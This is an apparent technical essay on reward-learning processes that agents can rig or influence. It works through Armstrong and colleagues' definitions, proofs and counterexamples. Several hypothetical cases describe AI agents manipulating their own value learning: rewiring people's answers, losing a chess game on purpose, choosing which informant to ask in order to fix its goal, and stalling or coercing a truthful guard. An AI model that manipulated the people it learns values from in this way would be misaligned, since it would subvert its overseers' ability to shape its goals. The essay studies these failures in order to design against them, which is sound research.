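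*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) finds a similar trade-off when the changing values belong to a person. Rewarding a system according to the person's values at each moment gives it a reason to change them, while rewarding it according to the person's initial values will probably lock those values in.

In the comments on the April post about the learning process, another reader proposed a system that would act on its best current guess about people's values and accept any corrections, but also ask whichever questions it expected to be most informative. Armstrong objected that this could be extremely manipulative, since some series of questions might lead a person to agree to be lobotomised and kept in drugged bliss. The reader answered that if the system's scores obeyed conservation of expected evidence, it could never expect a series of questions to raise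 any outcome's score on average. Armstrong replied that this was his definition of an unriggable process.

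## The definition of an unriggable learning process and what it rules out, 2020

In 2018, Armstrong defined a learning process as unriggable if the agent's running estimate was Bayesian and did not depend on what the agent planned to do next. In 2020, Armstrong and colleagues replaced both requirements with a single condition on what the agent believes when the episode ends. They also offered a proof that an agent whose learning meets this condition never makes a certain kind of self-defeating choice, but the proof needs an assumption they don't state.

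### The notation

An episode lasts n turns. On each turn the agent takes an action a and receives an observation o, both from finite sets. A history of length m is h_m = a₁o₁a₂o₂…a_mo_m, and is complete when m = n. A policy π gives P(a | h_m, π), the probability that the agent takes action a after history h_m. An environment μ gives P(o | h_m a, μ), the probability that it then observes o. The agent's prior over environments is ξ.

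The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its actions and observations. When the agent works out how likely each environment is, the action probabilities cancel, because they are the same in every environment. The agent therefore learns about its environment from what it observes, not from the fact that it chose those actions.

A reward function R assigns one number to each complete history. This number corresponds to the total of the rewards that reinforcement learning usually gives on every turn. A learning process ρ gives P(R | h_n, ρ), the probability of each reward function given a complete history. The definition is deliberately broad, because any way of learning a reward function has to end with such probabilities, whether they come from a lever, a parent or a set of human ratings. *Reward function learning* had also let the probabilities depend on the agent's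 policy, but the 2020 definition drops that dependence.

Since reward functions assign numbers, we can scale them and add them together. The *expected reward function* of a complete history is the average of the candidates, weighted by their probabilities:

e(h_n) = Σ_R P(R | h_n, ρ) × R

This average is a reward function. If a history leaves a robot 70% sure that its task is cooking and 30% sure that it is washing, e scores any course of events at 0.7 times its cooking score plus 0.3 times its washing score.

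### The condition

A learning process ρ is *unriggable* for the prior ξ if, from every partial history h_m, the following sum is the same for every policy π:

Σ P(h_n | h_m, π, ξ) × e(h_n), summed over all complete histories h_n

The sum is the reward function that the agent expects to end up with on average. If any policy can change it, the process is *riggable*.

Checking the condition at the start of the episode is enough. Suppose two policies led to different averages from some later history that the agent could reach. The agent could follow one policy up to that history and then continue with either of the two. The two resulting policies would have different averages at the start.

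If the process is unriggable, the sum has a single value at each partial history, which we can call e(h_m). Now let the agent take some action a. It will observe o with probability P(o | h_m a, ξ), and from then on its expected reward function will be e(h_m a o). So a policy that begins with a gives the sum the value on the right below, and since every policy gives the same value:

e(h_m) = Σ_o P(o | h_m a, ξ) × e(h_m a o), for every action a

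The expected reward function is therefore a martingale whatever the agent does. The converse also holds. If this equation holds after every history and for every action, working back from the end of the episode shows that no policy changes the average. In 2018, Armstrong had to require that the running estimate behave this way, but in 2020 the designers need to specify only the final probabilities, and the running estimate follows from them.

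### Three beliefs about two parents

The simplest test is the child who asks one parent for career advice. The child's banking reward function, R_B, gives 10 to every history, and its medical reward function, R_D, gives 1. Armstrong and colleagues keep these rewards and the child's trust in either parent's answer fixed, and change only what the child believes its parents will say.

| What the child believes | Expected reward function if it asks its mother | If it asks its father | Riggable? |
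|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and are equally likely to say banker or doctor | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | No |
| They answer independently, and each is equally likely to say either | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | No |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | R_B | R_D | Yes |

In the top two rows the child expects to score 5.5 whichever parent it asks, so it has no reason to prefer either. In the bottom row it expects 10 from its mother and 1 from its father. Armstrong and colleagues say this is hardly learning, because the child chooses its career by choosing which parent to ask.

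The learning rule is the same in all three rows, so whether the process is riggable depends on the child's prior. In general, the process is unriggable exactly when the child thinks each parent is equally likely to say "banker". This can be true even if the child is certain that the parents disagree, as long as it thinks each is equally likely to be the one who favours banking.

The top two rows also differ in a way the table doesn't show. If the parents agree, asking either one reveals an answer that the environment has already fixed. If they answer independently, they may disagree, and then the child's choice of parent determines its career, although the child can't predict which career that choice will lead to. Only the process in the top row is *uninfluenceable*, a stronger property that Armstrong and colleagues define separately.

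### Fixing the average or fixing each probability

Armstrong's equation 2 of 2015 requires the expected probability of each utility function to equal the agent's present belief. *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, from 2018, calls a learning process "unbiased" if the expected probability of each reward function is the same under every policy. The 2020 condition also compares policies, but it requires only the average reward function to be the same.

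A policy that can't change any candidate's expected probability can't change the average either. The reverse is also true if there are two different candidates, because each mixture of banking and medicine comes from only one pair of weights. So all these conditions are equivalent for the child in the table.

With three candidate reward functions, a learning process can be unriggable and still violate equation 2. Suppose a parent may also recommend running a hospital's finances, and that the reward function for this career, R_H, is exactly ½R_B + ½R_D. The mother is certain to recommend the hospital job. The father is equally likely to recommend banker or doctor. Whichever parent the child asks, its expected reward function is ½R_B + ½R_D, so the process is unriggable. But the expected probability of R_H is 1 if the child asks its mother and 0 if it asks its father, which violates equation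 2.

A designer has reason to care whether an agent becomes certain of R_H or will always be evenly split between R_B and R_D, because some dominated choices depend on the difference. There is still a reasonable case for the looser condition, since any given history gets the same score from both agents and they therefore make the same choices.

The 2020 condition also only partly closes the gap that Armstrong had added equation 3 to close, because whether it rules out the problem depends on when the agent can ask which option is moral. In his mixed case, the agent can make three of one thing and one of the other, and a reliable source would tell it that the moral option is the hard one. If the agent must decide whether to ask before it learns which option is hard, the average stays evenly split between cake and death either way, so the process is unriggable even though the agent still prefers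 not to ask. If the agent could wait until it knew that cake was easy, asking would move the average all the way to death while not asking would leave it evenly split, so the process would be riggable.

### Choices that are worse by every reward function

To find out what riggable learning can cost, we need the score that the agent maximises. The value of a policy is:

V(π) = Σ P(h_n | π, ξ) × Σ_R P(R | h_n, ρ) × R(h_n), with the outer sum over all complete histories h_n

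The agent scores each complete history by the reward functions it will believe in at the end of that history, as in equation 1 of the 2015 paper.

In *Towards Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Armstrong and Leike had already written about agents that learn a reward function while acting on it. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour. The reader who responded to *Why we want unbiased learning processes* by suggesting that agents act on their current estimate thought this would also avoid the problem in the 2016 paper.

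The post's example has one turn and two actions. Action a₀ makes the reward function R₀ correct, and action a₁ makes R₁ correct. R₀ gives 2 to a₀ and 3 to a₁, while R₁ gives 0 to a₀ and 1 to a₁. Both functions rate a₁ higher by 1. But the agent scores a₀ by R₀ and a₁ by R₁, so it compares 2 with 1 and chooses a₀.

Armstrong and colleagues get the same result in the child example by subtracting 1 from both reward functions if the child asks its mother. The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor. Asking the mother is then worth 9 by the banking function and 0 by the medical one, while asking the father is worth 10 and 1 respectively. The child would do better to ask its father whichever career is right, but it scores each option by the career that parent will name, so it compares 9 with 1 and asks its mother.

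A policy *sacrifices reward with certainty* to another policy if every one of its possible outcomes is worse than every possible outcome of the other, according to every reward function the agent might learn. The comparison can start from any partial history, so the definition also covers an agent that starts sacrificing reward partway through an episode.

The words "every outcome" matter because a sensible agent may choose a policy that looks worse *on average* by every reward function. In an example from the 2018 post, an agent is evenly split between two reward functions, and doing nothing scores 0 on both. The agent could instead find out which function is correct and maximise it, scoring 1 on that function and −2 on the other. The policy's expected score on either function is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−2) = −½, which is worse than doing nothing. The policy is still a good one, because it always scores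 1 on the function that turns out to be correct.

The child that pays its mother, like the child who takes a cookie before anyone can forbid it, is maximising one fixed reward function. This child's function gives 9 for hearing "banker" from its mother and 1 for hearing "doctor" from its father. If a designer installed this function directly, the child would behave in exactly the same way but would have nothing to learn. Its learning process would be trivially unriggable, and the child would sacrifice nothing, because 9 is more than 1 under its only possible reward function.

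Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that nobody can deduce from an agent's combined reward function whether its learning process is riggable, so they judge the process and not the agent's behaviour. The charge of self-defeat therefore depends on treating the candidates as things the agent was supposed to learn about. Designers who set out to build a learner presumably do treat them that way. Someone who watched the child without knowing how its designers had divided up its goal would have no grounds for the charge.

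### Proposition 6 and an exception to it

Armstrong and colleagues call their Proposition 6 "a mild positive" for unriggable learning. Under this proposition, the policy that maximises the value of an unriggable learning process never sacrifices reward with certainty to any other policy.

The proof starts from the assumption that the best policy does sacrifice reward compared with some alternative. Then, for each reward function R, there is a gap between the best outcome of the sacrificing policy and the worst outcome of the alternative. We choose a number g(R) inside each gap. In the example of the child who must pay its mother, g(R) could be 9.5 for the banking function, where the gap is between 9 and 10, and 0.5 for the medical one, where the gap is between 0 and 1.

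Suppose that each reward function R has the same expected probability, p(R), under both policies. The sacrificing policy always scores below g(R) on whichever function R the agent learns, so its value is less than Σ p(R) × g(R). The alternative always scores above g(R), so its value is more than that sum. The alternative is therefore better, which contradicts the assumption that the agent was following the best policy.

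If the parents answer independently, for example, the sum is ½ × 9.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 5. Asking the mother is worth ½ × 9 + ½ × 0 = 4.5 and asking the father is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5, so the child asks its father. The argument fails when the mother is sure to say banker and the father doctor, because the probabilities differ between the two policies, and the sum is 9.5 for asking the mother and 0.5 for asking the father.

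This version of the argument assumes that every function's expected probability is fixed, as the 2018 post's definition of "unbiased" requires. The post said that such a proof was possible but left it to a later paper. The 2020 condition fixes only the average reward function, so Armstrong and colleagues had to extend g from individual candidates to mixtures of them. They define g for a mixture as the corresponding mixture of the numbers chosen for the individual candidates.

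That works if there is only one way to make each mixture from the candidates. If a mixture can be made in two ways, they may give different answers, and the proposition can fail. For example, an agent might be able to go left or right. Going left teaches it reward function A or B, and going right teaches it C or D, with even odds in both cases. The table lists the reward each function gives each outcome.

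| Outcome | Function learned | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, first result | A | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Left, second result | B | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Right, first result | C | −1 | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| Right, second result | D | −1 | −1 | −3 | 1 |

In every row, A and B add up to the same number as C and D. So ½A + ½B and ½C + ½D are the same reward function, and the process is unriggable by the 2020 definition. Going left is worth 0, because the agent always learns the function that gives its outcome 0. Going right is worth 1, so the agent goes right, even though all four functions rate both left outcomes above both right outcomes.

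This process would fail Equation 2, since the expected probability of A is ½ if the agent goes left and 0 if it goes right. The proposition is therefore true if each candidate's expected probability is fixed. It is also true under the 2020 definition if each mixture of the candidates can be made in only one way, which always holds for two different candidates. The exception is somewhat contrived and doesn't affect any of the paper's examples, but a designer with a long list of related reward functions couldn't assume that their mixtures were all distinct.

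Even where the proposition holds, it allows some strange behaviour. Suppose a robot is about to receive either a pizza or a mop, with equal probability. Its owner will tell it to value washing if it gets the pizza and cooking if it gets the mop. The robot can reverse these instructions beforehand, but doing so lowers its score by 1. With the pizza, it scores 10 by the cooking function and 0 by the washing function. With the mop, it scores 0 by the cooking function and 10 by the washing function. If the robot leaves the instructions alone, it always gets the wrong item for its task and scores 0, whereas if it reverses them, it always scores 9.

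The two tasks are equally likely whether or not the robot pays, so the process satisfies equation 2 and is unriggable by the 2020 definition. (It violates equation 3, because if the pizza arrives, paying moves the probability of cooking from 0 to 1.) The robot pays, although it would have scored 1 more by keeping its money, whichever tool arrives and whichever function we judge by. This isn't a sacrifice with certainty, because that definition compares outcomes across different situations, and Proposition 6 rules out only policies whose best result is worse than the alternative's worst. A robot that paid and received the pizza scores 9 for cooking, more than the 0 scored by a robot that didn't pay and received the mop.

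### One relabelling away

Riggable learning doesn't always lead to a sacrifice. Suppose the child thinks there is a 55% chance that its mother would say banker and a 45% chance that its father would. With the charge of 1, asking the mother is worth 0.55 × 9 + 0.45 × 0 = 4.95, and asking the father is worth 0.45 × 10 + 0.55 × 1 = 5.05, so the child asks its father. With these rewards, asking the mother is better only if her probability of saying banker is more than one ninth higher than the father's, in absolute terms.

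Theorem 7 is about what could happen if the rewards were different. Armstrong and colleagues define a *relabelling*, σ, as a rule that replaces every reward function with another one. The rule must turn any mixture of functions into the same mixture of their replacements, and must never give two functions the same replacement. The agent's probabilities stay the same. If the child had a 55% chance of learning the banking function, it has a 55% chance of learning that function's replacement.

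The theorem states that a learning process is riggable if and only if some relabelling makes the agent's best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. To prove that a riggable process has such a relabelling, Armstrong and colleagues build one:

1. Take the longest history from which the agent's policy can still change the average reward function. Two policies that lead to different averages must choose different actions there, say a and a′. If they chose the same action, the agent would still be able to rig the process one turn later, and there would be a longer history to take.
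2. Consider reward functions of a very simple kind. Each gives 0 to any history that doesn't include a or a′ at that point, some number c to every history that continues with a, and c + 1 to every history that continues with a′. All these functions rate a′ higher than a by exactly 1.
3. Choose the relabelling so that every candidate becomes a function of this kind. The average that the agent expects after a must become the function with c = 1, and the average it expects after a′ must become the one with c = −1.
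4. Action a is then worth 1, action a′ is worth −1 + 1 = 0, and anything else is worth 0. The agent chooses a, though every function it might learn gives more to a′.

Suppose the mother has a 55% chance of answering "banking" and the father has a 45% chance, and let a be asking the mother and a′ be asking the father. The replacement for the banking function gives 10 for asking the mother and 11 for asking the father. The replacement for the medical function gives −10 and −9. With these replacements, the expected value of asking the mother is 0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × (−10) = 1, and that of asking the father is 0.45 × 11 + 0.55 × (−9) = 0. The child therefore asks the mother because she is ten percentage points more likely to say "banking", even though asking the father gives one more point under either function.

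This matters because designers use a learning process when they don't know the right reward function. If the process is riggable, they can't rule out a sacrifice by looking at the process alone, because whether one occurs also depends on how much the candidates reward different things. The theorem doesn't show how often realistic candidates would cause trouble. The relabelled functions are very artificial, because they ignore everything that happens after the crucial action.

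The construction also seems to break the paper's own rule about relabelling. Each function of the kind in step 2 is determined by a single number, c, so they all lie on one line. If the agent has only two candidates, their mixtures also form a line, and the relabelling can match the two lines point for point. But three candidates, none of which is a mixture of the others, have mixtures that fill a plane. No rule that preserves mixtures can map a plane onto a line without giving some different functions the same replacement. If the child were also considering law, for instance, the legal function might get the same replacement as some mixture of banking and medicine.

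Replacing each function R with σ(R) + εR instead, where ε is a small positive number, fixes this. The added term ensures that different functions have different replacements when ε is small enough. The gap of 1 between a′ and a changes only slightly, so a′ still scores higher than a under every candidate. The agent's best policy still takes a, because there are finitely many deterministic policies and those that were worse before were worse by at least a fixed positive amount. So every riggable process has a relabelling of the kind described in the theorem.

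The other half of the theorem is that an unriggable process never leads to a sacrifice under any relabelling. It depends on Proposition 6 and has the same exception. The agent that goes right is a counterexample even if we leave A, B, C and D as they are. Both halves of the theorem hold if no mixture of the candidates can be made in two different ways.

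## Manipulation that leaves the average unchanged, and uninfluenceable learning

An agent can interfere with what it learns and still leave the expected result unchanged. In 2016, Armstrong imagined an AI that learns its values from people's answers and considers two utility functions equally likely. He listed five things it might do:

- ask nothing
- ask casually
- ask emphatically
- build a robot that rewires people at random to give one answer or the other
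- build a robot that works out which answer people are about to give, then rewires them to give the opposite one

All five conserve expected ethics, because the AI's expected probability for each function stays at ½. The last one does so only at even odds. If there were an 80% chance that people would favour the first function, reversing their answers would cut that chance to 20%. Random rewiring can conserve expected ethics at any odds, since the AI can build the robot to give each answer with the same probability that the AI already assigns to hearing it.

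Armstrong then split the problem of learning values into three aims: the agent should want to learn, its learning should be unbiased (it doesn't try to push the result toward a particular goal), and its learning should be safe (the process doesn't lead it to damage the world). Conservation of expected ethics is only the second aim. He judged that traditional value learning achieved only the first, and that an agent indifferent to changes in its values achieved only the third. He thought an AI sealed off from the world might achieve all three if it tried to work out what people would have valued had it never existed.

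### The infant and the chess player

Building either robot would be unsafe, but an agent can also undermine its own learning without hurting anyone. Armstrong gave the example in April 2018 of the robot that must either cook or wash. An adult, who wants one of the two chores done, is two squares to the east. An infant, who answers at random, is one square to the west. The robot treats the first answer it hears as final. It thinks each person is equally likely to say "cook" or "wash", so its expected probability for each task is ½ no matter whom it asks, and the learning process is unriggable.

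With the same rewards as before, asking the adult is still worth 0.5 on average. Asking the infant saves two turns and is worth 0.6, so the robot prefers to ask the infant. If only the adult's wishes matter, a robot that obeys the infant does the wrong chore half the time, and its true expected score is 0.225.

The robot gains from a random answer because being certain of its task raises its score. *Uninfluenceable agents*, a 2017 post, describes this as artificial learning that agents may turn to when real learning is slow or incomplete. In its example, an agent can wait for a person to confirm the right reward function or immediately pick one at random. The odds of ending up with each reward function are even in both cases, so picking at random is unbiased.

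In a more extreme example from Armstrong and colleagues, the agent completely reverses what it learns from a coin toss. The toss decides which side the agent plays in a chess game. On heads, it plays white and scores 1 if white wins. On tails, it plays black and scores 1 if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Each function still has a probability of ½, so this process is also unriggable. But suppose the agent would earn its reward in half its games by playing honestly, and can always lose on purpose. Its expected reward is 0.5 if it leaves the functions alone and 1 if it swaps them, so it swaps them and loses deliberately.

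### Tying the reward function to the environment

Armstrong noticed that the infant example would become riggable if the robot knew that the adult would say "wash". Asking the adult would then make washing certain, while asking the infant would leave the odds even. He wanted a condition that would hold whatever else the agent learned, so he made the reward function depend on the environment.

Let η be a rule that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, P(R | η, μ). A learning process ρ is *uninfluenceable* for the prior ξ if there is some η such that, for every reward function and every complete history:

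P(R | h_n, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h_n, ξ)

The first factor on the right specifies what is correct in an environment. This may be a matter of chance, but it does not depend on what the agent does. The second factor represents what the agent has learned about which environment it is in, and only this factor changes as the agent acts and observes.

For example, when the child's parents agree, η makes banking the correct career in the environment where both would say "banker" and medicine the correct career in the other.

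Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Take any partial history h_m and any policy π. The probability that the agent expects to give R at the end of the episode is:

1. Σ P(h_n | h_m, π, ξ) × P(R | h_n, ρ), summed over all complete histories h_n
2. = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × [Σ P(h_n | h_m, π, ξ) × P(μ | h_n, ξ)]
3. = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h_m, ξ)

Line 2 substitutes the definition and changes the order of the sums. Line 3 applies conservation of expected evidence to the environment μ, which removes the policy from the expression.

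This is stronger than the 2020 definition of unriggable, because it fixes the expected probability of every reward function, not just the average of the reward functions. An uninfluenceable process therefore satisfies equation 2 of the 2015 paper. It also avoids the exception to Proposition 6, so the agent's best policy never sacrifices reward with certainty.

The definition assumes that there is something for the environment to determine, and a reader of *Uninfluenceable agents* doubted this for some human values. Standard methods of learning from behaviour treat people's values as already existing when the AI starts observing. That may be right for "narrow" values, such as having a nice time now or staying in control of one's AI systems. But the reader thought people construct coherent preferences about the long-run future only by reflecting over time. Another reader replied that such preferences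 must already be implicit in the brain's algorithm, since otherwise people would have no reason to care how the reflection turned out. The first reader answered that caring about the reflection is itself a narrow value.

An uninfluenceable process could learn the result of someone's reflection if that result would be the same whatever the AI did. If the AI's behaviour affects the result, the person's environment alone doesn't determine it.

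### Parents who answer independently

When the parents answer independently, the child's process is unriggable, but Armstrong and colleagues show by contradiction that it is influenceable. In environment BD, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The other three environments, BB, DB and DD, are named in the same way, and each of the four has a probability of ¼.

Suppose the process is uninfluenceable, so that some η exists. If the mother says "banker", the child is in BB or BD, with equal probability, and is certain that banking is correct. An average of two probabilities can equal 1 only if both are 1, so banking must be correct in BD. If the father says "doctor", the child is in BD or DD, with equal probability, and is certain that medicine is correct, so medicine must also be correct in BD. Banking and medicine can't both have probability 1 in BD, so no such η exists.

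In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggested comparing the two properties to two measures of a medical treatment's effect. An unriggable process is like a treatment with no *average* effect, which might still help some patients and harm others equally. An uninfluenceable process is like a treatment with no effect on any *individual* patient. With independent parents, asking the father instead of the mother turns a banker into a doctor in BD and a doctor into a banker in DB, and the two effects cancel.

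The comparison also suggests why the stronger property is hard to check. A drug trial can't observe individual effects directly, because no patient both takes the drug and goes without it. Similarly, the child asks only one parent, so whether its learning process is uninfluenceable depends on what it assumes the other parent would have said.

### From unriggable to uninfluenceable

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, their Theorem 4. If ρ is unriggable for a prior ξ, there is another learning process ρ′, with a prior ξ′ over a possibly different set of environments, such that:

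- after every history and action, ξ′ gives each next observation the same probability as ξ
- after every complete history, ρ′ gives the same expected reward function as ρ
- ρ′ is uninfluenceable for ξ′

The new set can always be the set of all *deterministic* environments, in which each history and action leads to exactly one observation. The agent's score depends only on its expected reward function, so the same policies are best under ρ and ρ′.

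The proof constructs the required η, and the example of the independent parents illustrates the method. Let R_B be the banking function and R_D the medical one. The child starts with an average of ½R_B + ½R_D. Hearing "banker" from either parent shifts this average by ½R_B − ½R_D, and hearing "doctor" shifts it by the same amount in the other direction. The construction gives each environment the starting average plus the shifts from both parents' answers, even though the child asks only one parent. The last column of the table uses the original scores of 10 for banking and 1 for medicine.

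| What the parents would say | Reward function for that environment | Its score |
|---|---|---|
| Both say banker | 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D | 14.5 |
| Mother banker, father doctor | 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D | 5.5 |
| Mother doctor, father banker | 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D | 5.5 |
| Both say doctor | 3/2 R_D − 1/2 R_B | −3.5 |

If the mother says "banker", the first two environments are equally likely. Their reward functions average to ½(3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D) + ½(1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D) = R_B, as required, and the average score is 10. If she says "doctor", the reward functions of the last two environments average to R_D, and the average score is 1. The same check works for the father. These averages are correct because the mother's answer reveals her own shift but not the father's, and the unknown shift averages to zero in an unriggable process. In longer episodes, the construction adds a shift for every sequence of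 actions the agent might take.

The contradiction disappears because ρ′ uses different reward functions. *Probabilities weights sums pretty much the same for reward* points out that an agent maximising 0.5R₁ + 0.5R₂ can treat the weights as probabilities or as measures of importance. If the agent won't learn anything more about which function is right, both readings lead to the same behaviour. The weights 3/2 and −1/2 in the table can't be probabilities, but they do describe a single reward function, one that nobody had proposed as a candidate and that counts success in medicine against the child.

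The new reward functions aren't unique either. Armstrong and colleagues give an alternative in which the correct function is 2R_B if both parents would say "banker", 2R_D if both would say "doctor", and 0 if they would disagree. The averages after each answer are again R_B and R_D. Disagreement between the parents is worth 5.5 to the child in the earlier version and nothing in this one, yet the child behaves identically in both. So the theorem doesn't identify a fact that the child was learning about all along.

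*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (2021) offers a simpler replacement that keeps the original reward functions. A ghost has an opinion about the child's career. Once the child chooses a parent to ask, the ghost possesses that parent and answers with its own opinion. There are now only two environments, one for each opinion, and asking either parent reveals which one the child is in. Every question and answer has the same probability as before, but the process is now uninfluenceable.

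The difference appears if the child finds its mother's diary, and the diary raises the chance that she will say "banker" from 50% to 80% while the father's chance stays at 50%. The child then expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 from asking its mother and 5.5 from asking its father, so the process has become riggable. A diary written by the ghost would change both parents' probabilities equally. The post concludes that an unriggable process is uninfluenceable if it stays unriggable under any extra information. If the child might find a parent's diary during the episode, the process is riggable from the start, because the child can plan to ask its mother only if the diary makes "banker" more likely.

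### The chess coin as two separate facts

The construction behind Theorem 4 also works for the chess player, and the result shows that calling a process "uninfluenceable" can guarantee little. Let R_white be the function that rewards a win for white, and R_black the one that rewards any other result. If there are only two environments, heads and tails, the process is influenceable. When the coin lands heads, the agent learns R_white if it did nothing and R_black if it swapped the functions. The environment is the same in both cases, so no η can give both results.

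Now suppose that how the coin would land after the agent does nothing and how it would land after the agent swaps the functions are separate facts, each with even odds. There are four equally likely environments. The starting average is ½R_white + ½R_black, and adding the two shifts gives the following:

| Coin if the agent does nothing | Coin if it swaps the functions | Reward function for that environment |
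|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 1/2 R_white + 1/2 R_black |
| Heads | Tails | 3/2 R_white − 1/2 R_black |
| Tails | Heads | 3/2 R_black − 1/2 R_white |
| Tails | Tails | 1/2 R_white + 1/2 R_black |

If the agent does nothing and sees heads, the first two rows are equally likely and average to R_white. If it swaps the functions and sees heads, the first and third rows are equally likely and average to R_black. The results for tails also match the old process. The new process is therefore uninfluenceable, and after every history it gives the agent the same expected reward function as the old one. Swapping is still worth 1 and doing nothing 0.5, so the agent still swaps the functions and loses on purpose.

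We can keep the original reward functions by allowing only the environments in the two middle rows, each with probability 1/2. In these environments, swapping the functions also changes how the coin lands. If R_white is correct in the second row and R_black in the third, every history leads to the same reward function as in the original example. In the second row, the correct goal is for white to win, whatever the agent does. The agent would play white if it did nothing. By swapping the functions, it plays black instead and loses, which is a sensible way to make white win. The same behaviour counts as manipulation if the agent's choice can't affect the coin.

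So whether the process is uninfluenceable depends on which environments we allow. The agent acts once and sees one toss, and its observations have the same probabilities in all three versions.

Armstrong and colleagues discuss a similar case in their appendix. Two parents write down their answers, and the child chooses one parent, whose answer alone determines its career. The child then sees both answers, so it knows which of the four original environments it is in. If the mother wrote "banker" and the father "doctor", the correct function would have to be R_B if the child chose its mother and R_D if it chose its father, so the construction fails.

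To make it work, Armstrong and colleagues add twelve environments that they call impossible, in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. All sixteen environments are equally likely. An environment in which choosing the father changes an answer is balanced by another with the opposite change, so the child's observations are exactly as likely as before. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a 2020 post that introduces the paper, mentions this qualification when it states the theorem.

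The 2017 definition in *Uninfluenceable agents* was stricter, because it let designers replace an environment only with a *counterfactually equivalent* one. Armstrong (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, explains the idea for POMDPs, which are environments whose state the agent may only partly observe. Two environments are equivalent if a single agent could never tell them apart. They are counterfactually equivalent if several agents also couldn't tell them apart, even by comparing their observations after taking different actions in the same environment, with every chance event turning out the same way for all of them.

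In Armstrong's example, an agent chooses between two actions, each with two equally likely results. In one version the results are independent, as with the independent parents. In another, a single hidden fact determines both, as with the ghost. One agent can't tell which version it is in because it can take only one action. Two agents who took different actions might see a combination of results that is possible only if the results are independent.

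This test rules out both new versions of the chess coin. If one copy of the agent did nothing and saw heads while another swapped the functions and saw tails, they would know the agent's choice could affect the toss. The 2017 definition also required the starting state to determine the probabilities of the original reward functions, which rules out mixtures such as 3/2 R_white − 1/2 R_black.

Armstrong proves that, for any fixed number of turns, every POMDP has a counterfactually equivalent version in which the only randomness is in the starting state. His general method can produce far more states than necessary. For an example with five states, it produces 488,281,250, although eight would be enough. He also proves that all such versions allow the same learning processes based on knowledge of the starting state, so it doesn't matter which one designers use.

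### Conservation given every fact

*Uninfluenceable agents* describes an uninfluenceable process as one that is unriggable given all background information about the universe. This seems similar to equation 3 of Armstrong's 2015 work, which requires conservation of expected ethics given any fact, but it is not yet clear how close the two conditions are.

Let h be a fact that each environment settles regardless of what the agent does, such as "both parents would say banker". In an uninfluenceable process, the probability that R is correct given h is:

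P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

The agent's policy doesn't appear, so equation 3 holds for every such fact, as long as the equation is about what is *correct* given h.

It doesn't hold for what the agent will have *learned* in the environments where h is true. Suppose the parents agree, and the child may also ask neither of them. If both would say "banker" (h), the child's expected final probability for banking is 1 if it asks and ½ if it doesn't. The child that doesn't ask lacks knowledge of h but hasn't manipulated anything, and it would also become certain if someone told it h. A rule requiring the two final probabilities to be equal would therefore forbid learning.

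In 2015, Armstrong used equation 3 in the first sense for his mixed case, where a source would say that the moral option is the hard one.

An agent with an uninfluenceable process also has no reason to avoid free information. Substituting the definition of uninfluenceable into the formula for the value of a policy gives:

V(π) = Σ_μ P(μ | ξ) × Σ P(h_n | π, μ) × e_η(μ)(h_n), with the inner sum over all complete histories h_n

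Here e_η(μ) is the average reward function that η gives for the environment μ. Asking can't change this function, so free questions are harmless for the same reason as under equation 3.

Uninfluenceability also avoids equation 3's problem with facts such as "either I ask or cake is correct", because an environment doesn't determine whether they are true. *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*, the 2014 post about the overheard remark, suggested that one could splice dependent events into independent ones. Deterministic environments seem to do this. "I hear heads" depends on what the agent does, but "I would hear heads if I did nothing" doesn't.

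The same change weakens the guarantee. When heads and tails are the only environments, the environment determines whether the coin lands heads. The chess player then violates equation 3 because, given heads, the probability of R_white is 1 if it does nothing and 0 if it swaps the functions. With four environments, the environment no longer determines how the coin lands, only how it would land after each action. The new process satisfies equation 3 for both of those facts.

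The mixed case has the same loophole. Suppose the agent must decide whether to ask about morality before it learns which option is easy. If designers allow environments in which asking changes which option is easy, they can count this process as uninfluenceable, and the agent will still prefer not to ask. If it doesn't ask and finds that cake is easy, it can't tell which option *would have been* easy if it had asked, and it would need to know that to work out which option is moral.

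Uninfluenceability therefore meets the 2015 demand only for facts that the allowed environments determine. Someone still has to decide which facts the agent's actions can't affect. An agent that knows its choice doesn't affect the coin will assign zero probability to the two environments in which that choice does, and its learning process will then be influenceable. Designers testing for uninfluenceability should use the agent's actual beliefs about cause and effect, rather than any set of environments that makes the equations work.

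### Learning the wrong fact

A process can also be tied to a real fact that has little to do with what people want. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, an AI trying to learn whether people prefer cake or death meets two guards, one who always lies and one who never does. It might ask one of them at random and take the answer as final. According to the post, this is a proper learning process, even though the guard may be lying. If the guard says "cake", the AI has ruled out half the possibilities. Either the guard is truthful and people prefer cake, or the guard is lying and people prefer death.

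This seems right only if something other than the AI chooses which guard to ask. The guards always disagree, so an AI that chooses the guard also chooses the answer, just as a child whose parents disagree can choose the answer by choosing which parent to ask. If the AI doesn't know which guard is which, the process may be unriggable, but it isn't uninfluenceable.

The post contrasts this with a plan that sounds more careful, in which the AI works out which guard is truthful and accepts that guard's answer only when it is sure. Suppose the AI is almost sure which guard is truthful and expects that guard to say "cake", but would find death easier to maximise. It can then stop investigating just before it is sure, or use the delay to force the truthful guard to say "death".

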